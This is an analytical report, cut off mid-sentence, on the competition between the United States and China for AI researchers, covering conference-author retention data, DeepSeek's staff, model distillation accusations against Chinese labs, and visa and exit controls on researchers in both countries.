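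The rise in China's retention of researchers was alone enough to decide which country came first in 2025. Had retention stayed at 57%, about 7% of all authors would have been working outside China instead of in it. If they had all gone to the United States, the United States would still have led China by about 41% to 34%. American policy can influence retention, but it has much less influence over how many good researchers Chinese universities train.

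About two-fifths of Chinese university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly double the American proportion. In The Economist's sample, nine of the ten universities that had awarded authors the most first degrees were Chinese. Tsinghua alone accounted for 4% of all authors, compared with 1% for MIT, the leading American university.

Ma and Yang say retention has probably risen because graduates can find work more easily in China's growing AI industry and because tighter American visa rules make it harder for them to leave. Ma described the industry as "formidable", according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), and named DeepSeek and Moonshot as examples. China also recruits its researchers back from abroad. One programme, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research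 grants and help with housing. The Economist interviewed young researchers who had recently gone back or had divided their time between the two countries. Some still thought the United States had the stronger research environment, or complained about long hours at Chinese companies. On the whole, they thought good jobs, interesting work and being near their families made up for this.

The Economist projects that by 2028 China could have twice as many leading researchers as the United States if the trend of the past decade continues. If China's share of first degrees stayed at 57%, this would require a large further rise in its retention rate, to about 85%, even if every additional researcher who stayed would otherwise have worked in the United States. The American rate is 89%, so 85% is possible, but China's rate can't keep rising by 12 points every three years for much longer.

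### What the United States still attracts

The share of leading researchers working in the United States fell, but their number grew. NeurIPS had 9,617 authors in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025. If the authors whom Ma and Yang traced are typical of the rest, the number working in the United States roughly doubled, from about 4,500 to 8,800, while the number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400. Not all of this growth is new talent, since NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, and the average paper had more authors. Still, the figures show no sign of researchers leaving the United States in large numbers.

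Sheehan and Zhuang looked for such an exodus directly. MacroPolo's first tracker, which Sheehan helped write, sampled 675 authors from 2019. Of these, 100 had Chinese first degrees and were then at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to China and 3 were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Because the sample was only 100 people, the true share who stayed could be between about 79% and 92%. That range includes the historical rate for Chinese doctoral students, roughly 90% of whom have stayed in the United States long term. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan called the result "honestly quite surprising", given the political tension of those years.

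Even a few departures can matter a great deal. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to found Moonshot.

News reports have often quoted a ratio of 30 to 1 from Ma and Yang's study as further evidence of American pull, and several have garbled it. According to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*, for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States, one researcher moved from the United States to China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) refers to one researcher in China who "made the opposite journey". A reader could easily conclude that one Chinese researcher goes home for every 30 who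 stay. The Carnegie Endowment study in fact compares two other groups:

researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States ÷ researchers with American first degrees who work in China.

The ratio shows that China attracts very few people who began their studies in the United States, despite a new visa for scientists and generous research grants. It does not measure how many Chinese researchers return, because a Tsinghua graduate who takes a doctorate at Stanford and then goes home is in neither group.

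The ratio fell from 46 to 1 in 2022 to 30 to 1 in 2025, but the change doesn't mean much. Only about 630 of the traced authors with Chinese first degrees worked outside China in 2022. Even if all of them were in the United States, a ratio of 46 to 1 implies at most 14 people with American first degrees in China, and a few more or fewer would have changed the ratio considerably. The same calculation for 2025 gives at most about 60 people, some of whom may be Chinese citizens who went to an American university at 18.

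Ma and Yang also report that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures match the number of traced authors working in each country minus the number who took their first degree there (for China, 4,174 minus 5,903). They therefore reflect moves over whole careers, some of them decades ago, not just moves in 2025.

### How these findings fit together

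China is keeping a larger share of its graduates, but the number working abroad is also rising because the total has grown so quickly. Scaled up to the whole conference, the number of authors with Chinese first degrees rose from about 4,500 in 2022 to 14,700 in 2025. The share working outside China fell from 43% to 31%, while their number rose from about 1,900 to 4,600.

This also explains how the share of researchers in the United States with Chinese first degrees could rise by four points between 2022 and 2025, as Ma and Yang found. Other samples don't clearly show this rise. MacroPolo put the share at 38% in 2022 and The Economist put it at about 35% in 2025, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out a change of a few points in either direction.

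Sheehan and Zhuang's 87% covers people who had already settled or begun their training in the United States by 2019. China's retention rate covers everyone with a Chinese first degree, including the many younger authors who have entered the field since. Experienced researchers can therefore stay where they are while more new graduates choose China from the start. Sheehan and Zhuang suspected this was already happening but had little data on it.

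More Chinese researchers are also returning from study abroad. The Economist found that 12% of Chinese authors with foreign postgraduate degrees had returned to China by 2019, and 28% by 2025. These figures are compatible with the 87% because they aren't limited to people who studied in the United States, and they include recent graduates who went home as soon as they finished.

The United States depends more on Chinese-trained researchers than China does on American-trained ones, which matters to a government hoping to use talent as a means of control. About 97% of the researchers working in China took their first degree there, compared with about a third of those working in the United States. Washington therefore has few researchers of its own to withhold from China, but by most of these counts it would lose more than a third of its leading talent if its Chinese-trained researchers left.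 The 97% figure overstates China's self-sufficiency, since some of these people did their doctorates or early work abroad.

### Europe, India, South Korea and Singapore

China and the United States together have three-quarters of the researchers in Ma and Yang's sample. Europe has become slightly more attractive as a place to work since 2022, but it keeps only 60% of its graduates, and ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford have dropped out of the study's ranking of top institutions. *Talent in, Talent out*, by the European think tank interface, gives a more favourable picture. It uses professional profiles and job postings instead of papers, and finds that Germany, Finland and Switzerland have become better at keeping the AI professionals they train.

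India trains many researchers but keeps few. Only 10% of the 411 traced authors with Indian first degrees work in India, the lowest rate of any country or region in the study. India's share of first degrees fell from 6.2% in 2022 to 4% in 2025, although the number of Indian graduates at the conference almost certainly rose because the conference grew so much. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reported that a fifth of India's researchers stayed in 2022, up from almost none in 2019. That finding probably rested on about 50 people, so the apparent decline since then may not be real.

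South Korea's retention rate of 77% is second only to that of the United States, and KAIST, the country's leading science and technology university, rose from 15th to third in the ranking of institutions. In Singapore, the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. Researchers who leave China, or who can't get into the United States, therefore have strong alternatives elsewhere in Asia.

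### What conference papers leave out

Most people who publish at NeurIPS don't build frontier models, and many who build them publish little, since their employers treat what they know as a trade secret. Ma and Yang's sample also overrepresents academics relative to people in industry, which they say affects the trend for Europe but not the trends for China and the United States. Even if they are right, the bias could still affect the size of each country's share. Google led the ranking of institutions in 2022, and Peking University and Tsinghua now hold the top two places. Some of that change could come from Google's staff publishing less or not filling in their profiles.

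The share of people with links to China varies widely between staff lists from leading American companies. The Economist found that 15% of 483 people whom OpenAI credited with contributing to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is less than half the share of NeurIPS authors in the United States with Chinese first degrees, though the OpenAI list includes marketing and design staff. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's new "superintelligence" laboratory suggested that half came from China. Neither list gives a reliable figure for the whole industry.

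NeurIPS authors may also be too broad a group to call elite. Ma and Yang compare them to the Navy SEALs, an American special forces unit, but there were more than 25,000 of them in 2025. For 2022, MacroPolo separately traced all 955 authors whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, about the top 2% of the field. Far more of them worked in the United States than in any other country. China's lead among all authors in 2025 doesn't show that it has also overtaken the United States among the top 2%.

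Broader counts rank countries differently. Digital Science, a data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. In the professional profiles that interface uses, the United States and India have far more AI talent than any other country. Digital Science counts researchers, while interface also includes engineers in ordinary jobs. Public job profiles probably miss many people in China. NeurIPS applies a similar standard to every country, but none of these counts measures how many people could build a frontier model.

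A first degree is also a rough proxy for origin. Fei-Fei Li, one of the best-known AI researchers in the United States, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so the method would classify her as American. The 69% whom China has "retained" include doctoral students there, who may move abroad after graduating. By Digital Science's count, 47% of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with 30% in the West.

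Someone finishing an American doctorate in 2025 probably applied around 2019 or 2020, so recent visa restrictions and cuts to research funding will take years to show fully in the data. More recent evidence suggests that China's retention rate will keep rising. The Korean journalist 이, in *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*, cites an April 2026 Financial Times report in which three recruiters said they had helped about 30 AI researchers move from the United States to China in the previous twelve months, up from fewer than ten the year before. A careers adviser at Tsinghua said that the share of engineering graduates applying for American doctorates had fallen from about 50% before the pandemic to about 20%. Thirty people is a tiny fraction of the Chinese researchers in the United States, and recruiters have an interest in describing a busy market. The fall in applications matters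 more if it is typical of other universities, since most Chinese researchers in the United States first came as students.

Figures from the next NeurIPS conference may not be directly comparable with those from earlier years. In March 2026 NeurIPS said that it could not accept papers from organisations under US sanctions, a policy that Reuters reported would exclude Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. In response, the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped funding travel to the conference and said that NeurIPS papers would no longer count as qualifying work in its funding programmes, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*. That credit had given Chinese researchers a reason to choose NeurIPS over other conferences, and may have helped raise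 their numbers there in earlier years.

NeurIPS apologised the same day, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and changed the policy's text, as the state-run Global Times reported in *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. By then the China Computer Federation had asked researchers not to submit papers or provide services to the conference. NeurIPS (2026) scheduled this year's meeting for Sydney from 6 December, with parallel events in Atlanta and Paris. If China's share of authors falls at this meeting, the boycott will be at least as likely an explanation as a loss of talent.

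## How know-how crosses borders

Researchers who move between countries take their skills with them, but a company can also learn from a foreign rival without hiring anyone. It can read published papers, download models with public weights, or train its own model on the outputs of the rival's model. These routes differ in what knowledge they transfer, how fast they transfer it, and how much of the transfer a government can see.

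### What an experienced researcher carries

A company with enough chips, data and papers can still fail to train a good model, because much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a large training run stable. Engineers watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its data. The loss should fall fairly smoothly, but in large runs it sometimes jumps. The engineers then have to decide whether to wait for it to recover, go back to a saved copy of the weights and skip some data, or make each adjustment to the weights smaller. A wrong choice can waste days of computing on thousands of chips, and someone who has dealt with many such jumps is more likely to choose well.

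Choosing training data takes similar judgement. A team has to decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to include, how strictly to filter it, and when in training to introduce the best material. It can test mixtures on small models first, but a mixture that helps a small model may do little for a large one. People learn which small-scale results to trust mainly by relying on some that turn out not to hold at larger scale.

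Debugging also gets harder with scale. A chip that crashes is easy to find, but some faulty chips keep running and return slightly wrong numbers. Training then suffers, with symptoms much like those of poor data or a software error. An experienced engineer knows which causes to rule out first.

Researchers who change employers can use their know-how from the first day. They can also warn new colleagues off ideas that their old laboratory tried and dropped, which companies rarely publish. But this knowledge goes out of date as methods change. A government can track some of these moves through visa records, staff pages and the names on papers, but it can't see what researchers know or tell their colleagues.

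The career of Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, shows how hard it is to tell what knowledge a researcher takes across a border. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*, a summary of a New York Times article, contrasts him with two winners of the 2026 Fields Medal in mathematics, who also began their education in China but built their careers in the United States and Europe. Yang returned to China, but he was at Carnegie Mellon years before ChatGPT came out. He could have learned how to do research and made useful contacts there, but he could not have learned how to train a model like Kimi K3.

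Yao Shunyu, who worked on AI agents at OpenAI before joining Tencent, probably brought more recent knowledge with him. Tencent made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025, but outsiders can't tell how much of the company's later progress is due to him.

### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek publishes long lists of contributors, so its staff are easier to study. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications that records authors' affiliations, to look up everyone named on the company's first five papers. The Hoover Institution published their update, which adds two papers, in June 2026.

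| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People named on the papers | 223 | 356 |
| People with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever affiliated in China | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated in the United States | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 people with American ties in the first study, 31 spent a single year in the United States and only nine spent five years or more. At least 32 of the 49 ended up in China. In the update, 70% of everyone who had moved between countries ended up in China, and people who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay.

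These figures are good evidence that a Chinese company can build a strong model mostly with people who never studied or worked abroad. Even if the United States had refused visas to all Chinese students for the past twenty years, more than half of the people traced could have had the same careers.

The company's core researchers may have more foreign training than the wider group. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and only ten of them, about a third, have purely Chinese records, compared with 54% of everyone traced. Some of the other 21 may have no known affiliation. The wider group includes data annotators and compliance staff, who had less reason to train abroad, so the overall figure probably understates how much the main researchers learned in other countries.

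Neither study can show how often American-trained researchers go home. Zegart and Johnston started from people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so they were bound to find mostly people who now live in China. A Tsinghua graduate who took a doctorate at Stanford and joined Google would not be in their sample. Sheehan and Zhuang, who started from researchers in the United States, found that 87% had stayed.

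The 2025 study's data also contain some odd entries. They list DeepSeek authors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and at a company called Health First. They also show Wenfeng Liang, which is the name of DeepSeek's founder, moving back and forth between China and the United States, though the usual accounts put the founder's whole career in China. OpenAlex has probably merged some people who share a name. Merging adds both foreign affiliations and citations to a profile, which may partly explain why the 80 people with American ties appear to be the most accomplished in the group, with an average of 4,108 citations. The data could also miss time spent abroad, because someone who took a master's degree in another country without publishing anything would look as if they had never left.

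Researchers' affiliations don't show their indirect dependence on American research either. A researcher who has never left China may have had a professor with an American doctorate, and has certainly read American papers.

### Papers and downloadable models

A paper can spread a method around the world in a day, although a team may need months to make it work. Governments can see everything researchers publish, but not who uses it. Publication also spreads know-how from China to other countries. Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's method for handling long texts, and American companies were free to do the same. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations in the first Hoover study and 681 in the second, partly because other researchers quickly took up the company's 2025 papers.

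Releasing a model's weights transfers more than publishing a paper does, because other developers get a working model whose design they can study and which they can train further. But the weights don't include the training data or the reasons for the original developer's decisions, so a company that can adapt an open-weight model may still be unable to build its successor.

Open research lets a follower reach a given capability with less compute than the pioneer used. The pioneer pays for the experiments that fail, while a reader can start with the approach that worked. Methods also keep improving, so a company that trains later can do so more cheaply. Suppose better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by *r* every year. A follower that trails by *L* months then needs less compute than the pioneer by a factor of

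*r*^(*L*/12).

With a lag of seven months, the factor is 1.9 if *r* is 3, and 3.8 if *r* is 10.

Neither would make up for the American advantage in compute, which Parrack puts at about nine to one. To cancel it out in seven months, *r* would have to be about 43. The comparison is rough because the nine-to-one ratio covers all AI compute in each country, including what companies use to serve customers. Still, it suggests that published methods are probably not the only thing keeping Chinese companies so close. They also use their own methods, chips rented abroad and, to a disputed extent, distillation.

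Companies' own figures for their savings need careful reading. DeepSeek's $6 million figure for training V3 covers only the final training run. Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates that put the true compute costs at close to half a billion dollars, roughly 80 times as much. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4, released in November 2026 with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. If so, the model does as well as others 2.7 to four times its size. That doesn't mean it uses a quarter of the compute, because compute also depends on how much data the model trains on and how many of its parameters are active at once.

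### How distillation works and where it stops

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the fullest form of distillation, a "student" model learns to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities, so it learns how likely each alternative was as well as which token the teacher produced. A rival usually gets only the finished text, but it can still collect many of the teacher's answers, keep the good ones and train the student to produce similar text. Answers that include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the student can also learn how to reach a solution.

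Even a small collection of one model's answers can be useful for training another. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They described this openly in a November 2024 paper, one of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents that Reuters reviewed for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was paying for an expensive answer once and using it repeatedly.

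A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the student learns from grades instead of copying the teacher's answers, it could in principle become better than the teacher at the task.

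Distillation can't replace the rest of training. Pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, gives a model most of its basic ability and takes a great deal of compute. Distillation mainly helps with post-training, which improves how the model handles particular tasks. Chan draws this distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), and expects efforts to stop distillation to affect smaller updates sooner than flagship models. A student model also learns little about subjects that the teacher's answers don't cover. A company that relies on distillation has to wait for someone else's breakthrough, as the Shanghai researchers themselves warned.

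Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is very fast. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, the Chinese company redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The traffic consists of questions and answers sent over the internet, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. The American company that runs the model is usually best placed to notice distillation, but it has to infer the customer's purpose from patterns of use.

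### Accusations and replies

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made much larger claims in September. The table shows how many exchanges with Claude the company attributed to each laboratory or firm. The September figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

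| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Accused again |

These counts are a poor measure of how much anyone learned. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report are far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, but about 14 times the number of examples the Shanghai researchers used. The September totals also mix different activities. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and showed those customers its replies. It also says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and research new model designs. If that is true, Claude did some of the work of an experienced engineer,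 and a company may be able to get part of the tacit knowledge it lacks without hiring anyone.

The US government has made similar accusations since April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities. He argued that these campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named six companies. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy,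 CyberScoop reports. They also said that the activity had probably taken place "with Chinese government awareness", according to the Associated Press (2026).

China's embassy in Washington dismissed the April memo as "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. An American official told Reuters that when the US side raised the matter privately at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Zhipu and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

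### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a position between these, saying the advances depend "in significant part" on American models. All of them have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for example, supports export controls and argues that Chinese progress would look less like a failure of those controls if people knew how much of it came from distillation.

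The evidence that Chinese companies have trained on the output of American models is fairly strong. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed Kimi K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. A model could learn to do this from Claude conversations posted online, so the finding doesn't prove that the developer deliberately collected Claude's output for training. It also doesn't show how much the Claude text improved the model.

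Kratsios's more specific claim, that Moonshot distilled Fable 5, is harder to assess because he gave no public evidence for it. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) made this objection, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. Moonshot also had little time to distill Fable 5, which had been available for less than two months when Kimi K3 was announced. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV says Moonshot was already testing Kimi K3 internally in April or May. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in post-training, but they can hardly account for the pretraining of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

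The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers indirect evidence that Kimi K3 learned from Claude's answers. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% on a test of writing software exploits, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests of this kind, so a model that had learned mostly from Claude's answers would be weak in this field. But DeepSeek V4 Pro was also far behind on abstract puzzles and on translating programs between languages, which American companies have no reason to block, so Chinese models may instead do worse on the hardest tasks of every kind.

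The trend in the gap also counts against distillation as the main cause. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to Chinese companies in February and nearly 200 million in September. Yet Kimi K3, released in July, fell on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If distillation were driving most of their progress, such a large increase might be expected to put K3 above that line. This argument isn't conclusive, because Anthropic may have become better at detecting the exchanges, and Chinese progress might have slowed without the increase.

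More direct evidence comes from what happened when American companies strengthened their defences. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of safeguards against distillation, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The company still hoped to finish by the end of the year, until a new American rule on rented computing power threatened to delay the release into 2027. Another source said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. A different person, who knows Moonshot's operations, said the company expects that losing all access to overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

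These are anonymous accounts of events that are still unfolding. If they are right, distillation does save Chinese companies time, but the delay at Zhipu before the new rule was only weeks. Distillation could therefore plausibly explain part of the catch-up, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

### Which route matters most

Published research is probably the most important of the three. It reaches researchers in every Chinese laboratory, including the many at DeepSeek who have never worked abroad, and it provides the basic methods a company needs to make any use of a rival's answers. But it doesn't include what the leading American companies keep secret, so it better explains why China has capable laboratories than why they are only months behind.

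Distillation is probably the next most important factor in a gap measured in months. It works within days of a new model's release, and Chinese companies seem to have slowed down when it became harder. The movement of people has less effect over so short a period, because few researchers with recent experience at an American frontier laboratory go to China. The recruiters who spoke to the Financial Times had moved about 30 AI researchers in a year, some of whom may not have worked on frontier models.

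Over a decade, researchers probably matter more than distillation. Moonshot exists because Yang returned to China, and at least some of DeepSeek's core researchers appear to have trained abroad. Without teams like these, Chinese companies could have collected millions of Claude's answers and still had no strong model to train on them.

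## Controls on researchers in the United States and China

Because strong models depend on strong teams, both governments care where researchers work. American rules mostly determine who may enter the country and what technology they may see there. China tries to attract researchers too, but since 2025 it has also put growing limits on who may leave. The main restrictions are:

| Restriction | Who it covers | What triggers it | Who decides |
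|---|---|---|---|
| US deemed-export licence | Foreign nationals in the United States without permanent residence or asylum | Access to technology that would need a licence for their home country | Commerce Department |
| US proclamation of 2020 | Chinese graduate students and researchers on student or exchange visas | Links to an organisation that supports "military-civil fusion" | State Department and its consulates |
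| US H-1B fee of 2025 | Skilled workers hired from abroad | An employer's petition for a new visa | Department of Homeland Security |
| Chinese travel approval | Selected AI founders, researchers and executives, and some of their families | Any trip abroad | Agencies that news reports do not name |
| Chinese exit ban for technology violations | Chinese citizens | Breaking export or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | Commerce ministry and other central departments |
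| Older Chinese exit ban | Chinese citizens | Possible danger to national security or interests | Central government departments |

### American limits on access and entry

Under US export law, showing a controlled design to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. If an American maker of chipmaking machines hires an engineer from China, and would need a licence to send certain drawings to China, it generally needs one before showing them to the engineer. The Commerce Department decides whether to grant the licence after consulting other departments. Permanent residents are exempt, so the engineer can see the drawings without a licence after getting a green card.

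The rule does not apply to published information or to "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford can therefore help invent a new training method without a licence. The rule also has limited reach inside AI companies, because the government's control lists cover chips and chipmaking equipment in detail but largely leave out the know-how for training a language model. The companies mostly decide for themselves how much their Chinese employees learn about training.

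The 2020 proclamation, which President Trump issued in May of that year and President Biden kept, restricts entry to the country instead. It bars graduate students and researchers who have studied at, worked for or taken money from a Chinese organisation that supports military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of putting civilian research to military use. Undergraduates are exempt. The State Department has not published a list of the organisations, so applicants can't be sure whether their old university counts. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021) estimated that the proclamation would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. Because the restriction depends on past ties to these organisations, it can exclude a student who has never done military work and admit one who has no such ties but intends to steal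 secrets.

Most Chinese researchers who stay in the United States after a degree first work on their student visa, for up to three years in technical fields, and then move to an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Simon's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026) reports that Chinese nationals made up nearly a quarter of the technical graduates working on student visas in 2023. They also made up 12% of the H-1B workers the government approved that year.

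In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 payment to new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for twelve months. Homeland Security can waive it in the national interest. The department later explained that students already in the United States can switch to an H-1B without triggering the payment, so it doesn't affect the usual route for Chinese AI researchers. It does apply when an American employer hires someone directly from Beijing. Meta can easily afford the fee for a researcher it badly wants, but at a university the fee may exceed a young scientist's annual salary.

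The government also changed the annual H-1B draw in 2026. It used to pick applications at random, but now each application gets between one and four entries, depending on how the salary compares with others in the same occupation and area. This favours experienced researchers over new graduates. Both changes give rich companies an advantage in hiring foreign staff, and neither is aimed at China.

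The Trump administration has begun revoking the visas of Chinese students with ties to China's government, KrASIA reports, although Trump has also said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Many Chinese researchers in the United States avoid trips abroad for fear that American officials won't let them back in, according to Metz and Tan in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. This uncertainty works rather like an exit restriction for those already in the country, and it gives those still deciding where to study a reason to go elsewhere.

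### Prosecutions and their side effects

Visa officers have to predict who might take secrets, but prosecutors can act after someone has taken them. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Starting in May 2022, Ding copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that connects them in large clusters. According to the indictment, he pasted text from the files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not discover the copying until late 2023, by which time he had founded an AI company in China.

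The Ding case shows that the risk of theft by employees is real, but a conviction in 2026 can't recover files he copied in 2022. Trade-secret law also protects particular confidential information, not the general skill an engineer gains by using it. If Ding had taken only his experience to China, prosecutors would probably have had no case.

From November 2018 to February 2022 the Justice Department pursued such cases through a programme called the China Initiative. It was supposed to concentrate on economic espionage, but prosecutors increasingly charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese funding or jobs. A 2021 analysis by MIT Technology Review found that nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. Several of the best-known prosecutions collapsed, including the case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, which the government dropped in January 2022. The department closed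 the programme a month later, partly because of the perception of bias, but said it would continue to bring espionage cases.

In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked scientists of Chinese origin through the affiliations on their papers and found that a growing number were leaving the United States for China. According to a summary by a Stanford research centre, departures rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The same project surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin and found that 61% had thought about leaving.

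It is hard to tell how much of the rise the China Initiative caused. Departures were already increasing before 2018, Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted travel from 2020. Most people can also stay even when departures rise sharply. If 2% of a group leaves each year, a 75% rise brings that to 3.5%. Simon cites National Science Foundation figures showing that 83% of Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. Most of them had been there throughout the China Initiative. The rate for earlier graduates, measured at least five years after the degree, was between 85% and 95%, so there may have been a small decline, but not an exodus.

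The effect may be larger on people who had not yet come to the United States. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that growing tension between the two countries made ethnically Chinese graduate students 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. Those who did attend were only 4% less likely to stay. In both cases, more of them went to other English-speaking countries. This fits the pattern among AI researchers: established people mostly stayed, while younger ones increasingly started their careers elsewhere. A researcher whom the United States turns away therefore doesn't necessarily end up in China.

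Total Chinese enrolment at American universities has also fallen. It peaked at 372,000 in 2019, and Simon's figures by subject imply about 266,000 in the academic year 2024–25. American policy doesn't explain the whole fall, part of which is due to the pandemic and better universities in China.

### China's limits on leaving

Beijing's controls began as advice. In March 2025, the government reportedly told leading AI executives to avoid travelling to the United States because it worried about leaks, theft and foreign recruiters, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some engineers at private companies already had to report their travel plans but did not always need approval.

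By May 2026 the advice had become a requirement for some people. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times based on anonymous sources, reports that selected founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek must get official approval before going abroad. China has long had similar rules for nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state firms, but applying them at private companies is new. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, not simply by rank or employer. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek asked some of its staff to hand in their passports.

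In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also need permission to travel abroad, even for a short holiday. Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (2026), a Taiwanese account of that report, adds that officials expect to lengthen the list. The stated aim is to prevent technology leaks. Observers suspect the rule is also meant to make it harder for a whole family to leave for good, since a researcher is more likely to return from a conference if the family has stayed behind.

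No published rule sets out this approval system, so outsiders can't tell how many people it covers, how often officials refuse or whether anyone can appeal. It is easy to confuse it with the exit-entry regulation that came into force on 15 September 2026, which does have a public text. Article 4 of that regulation, in the English version in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives officials three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving:

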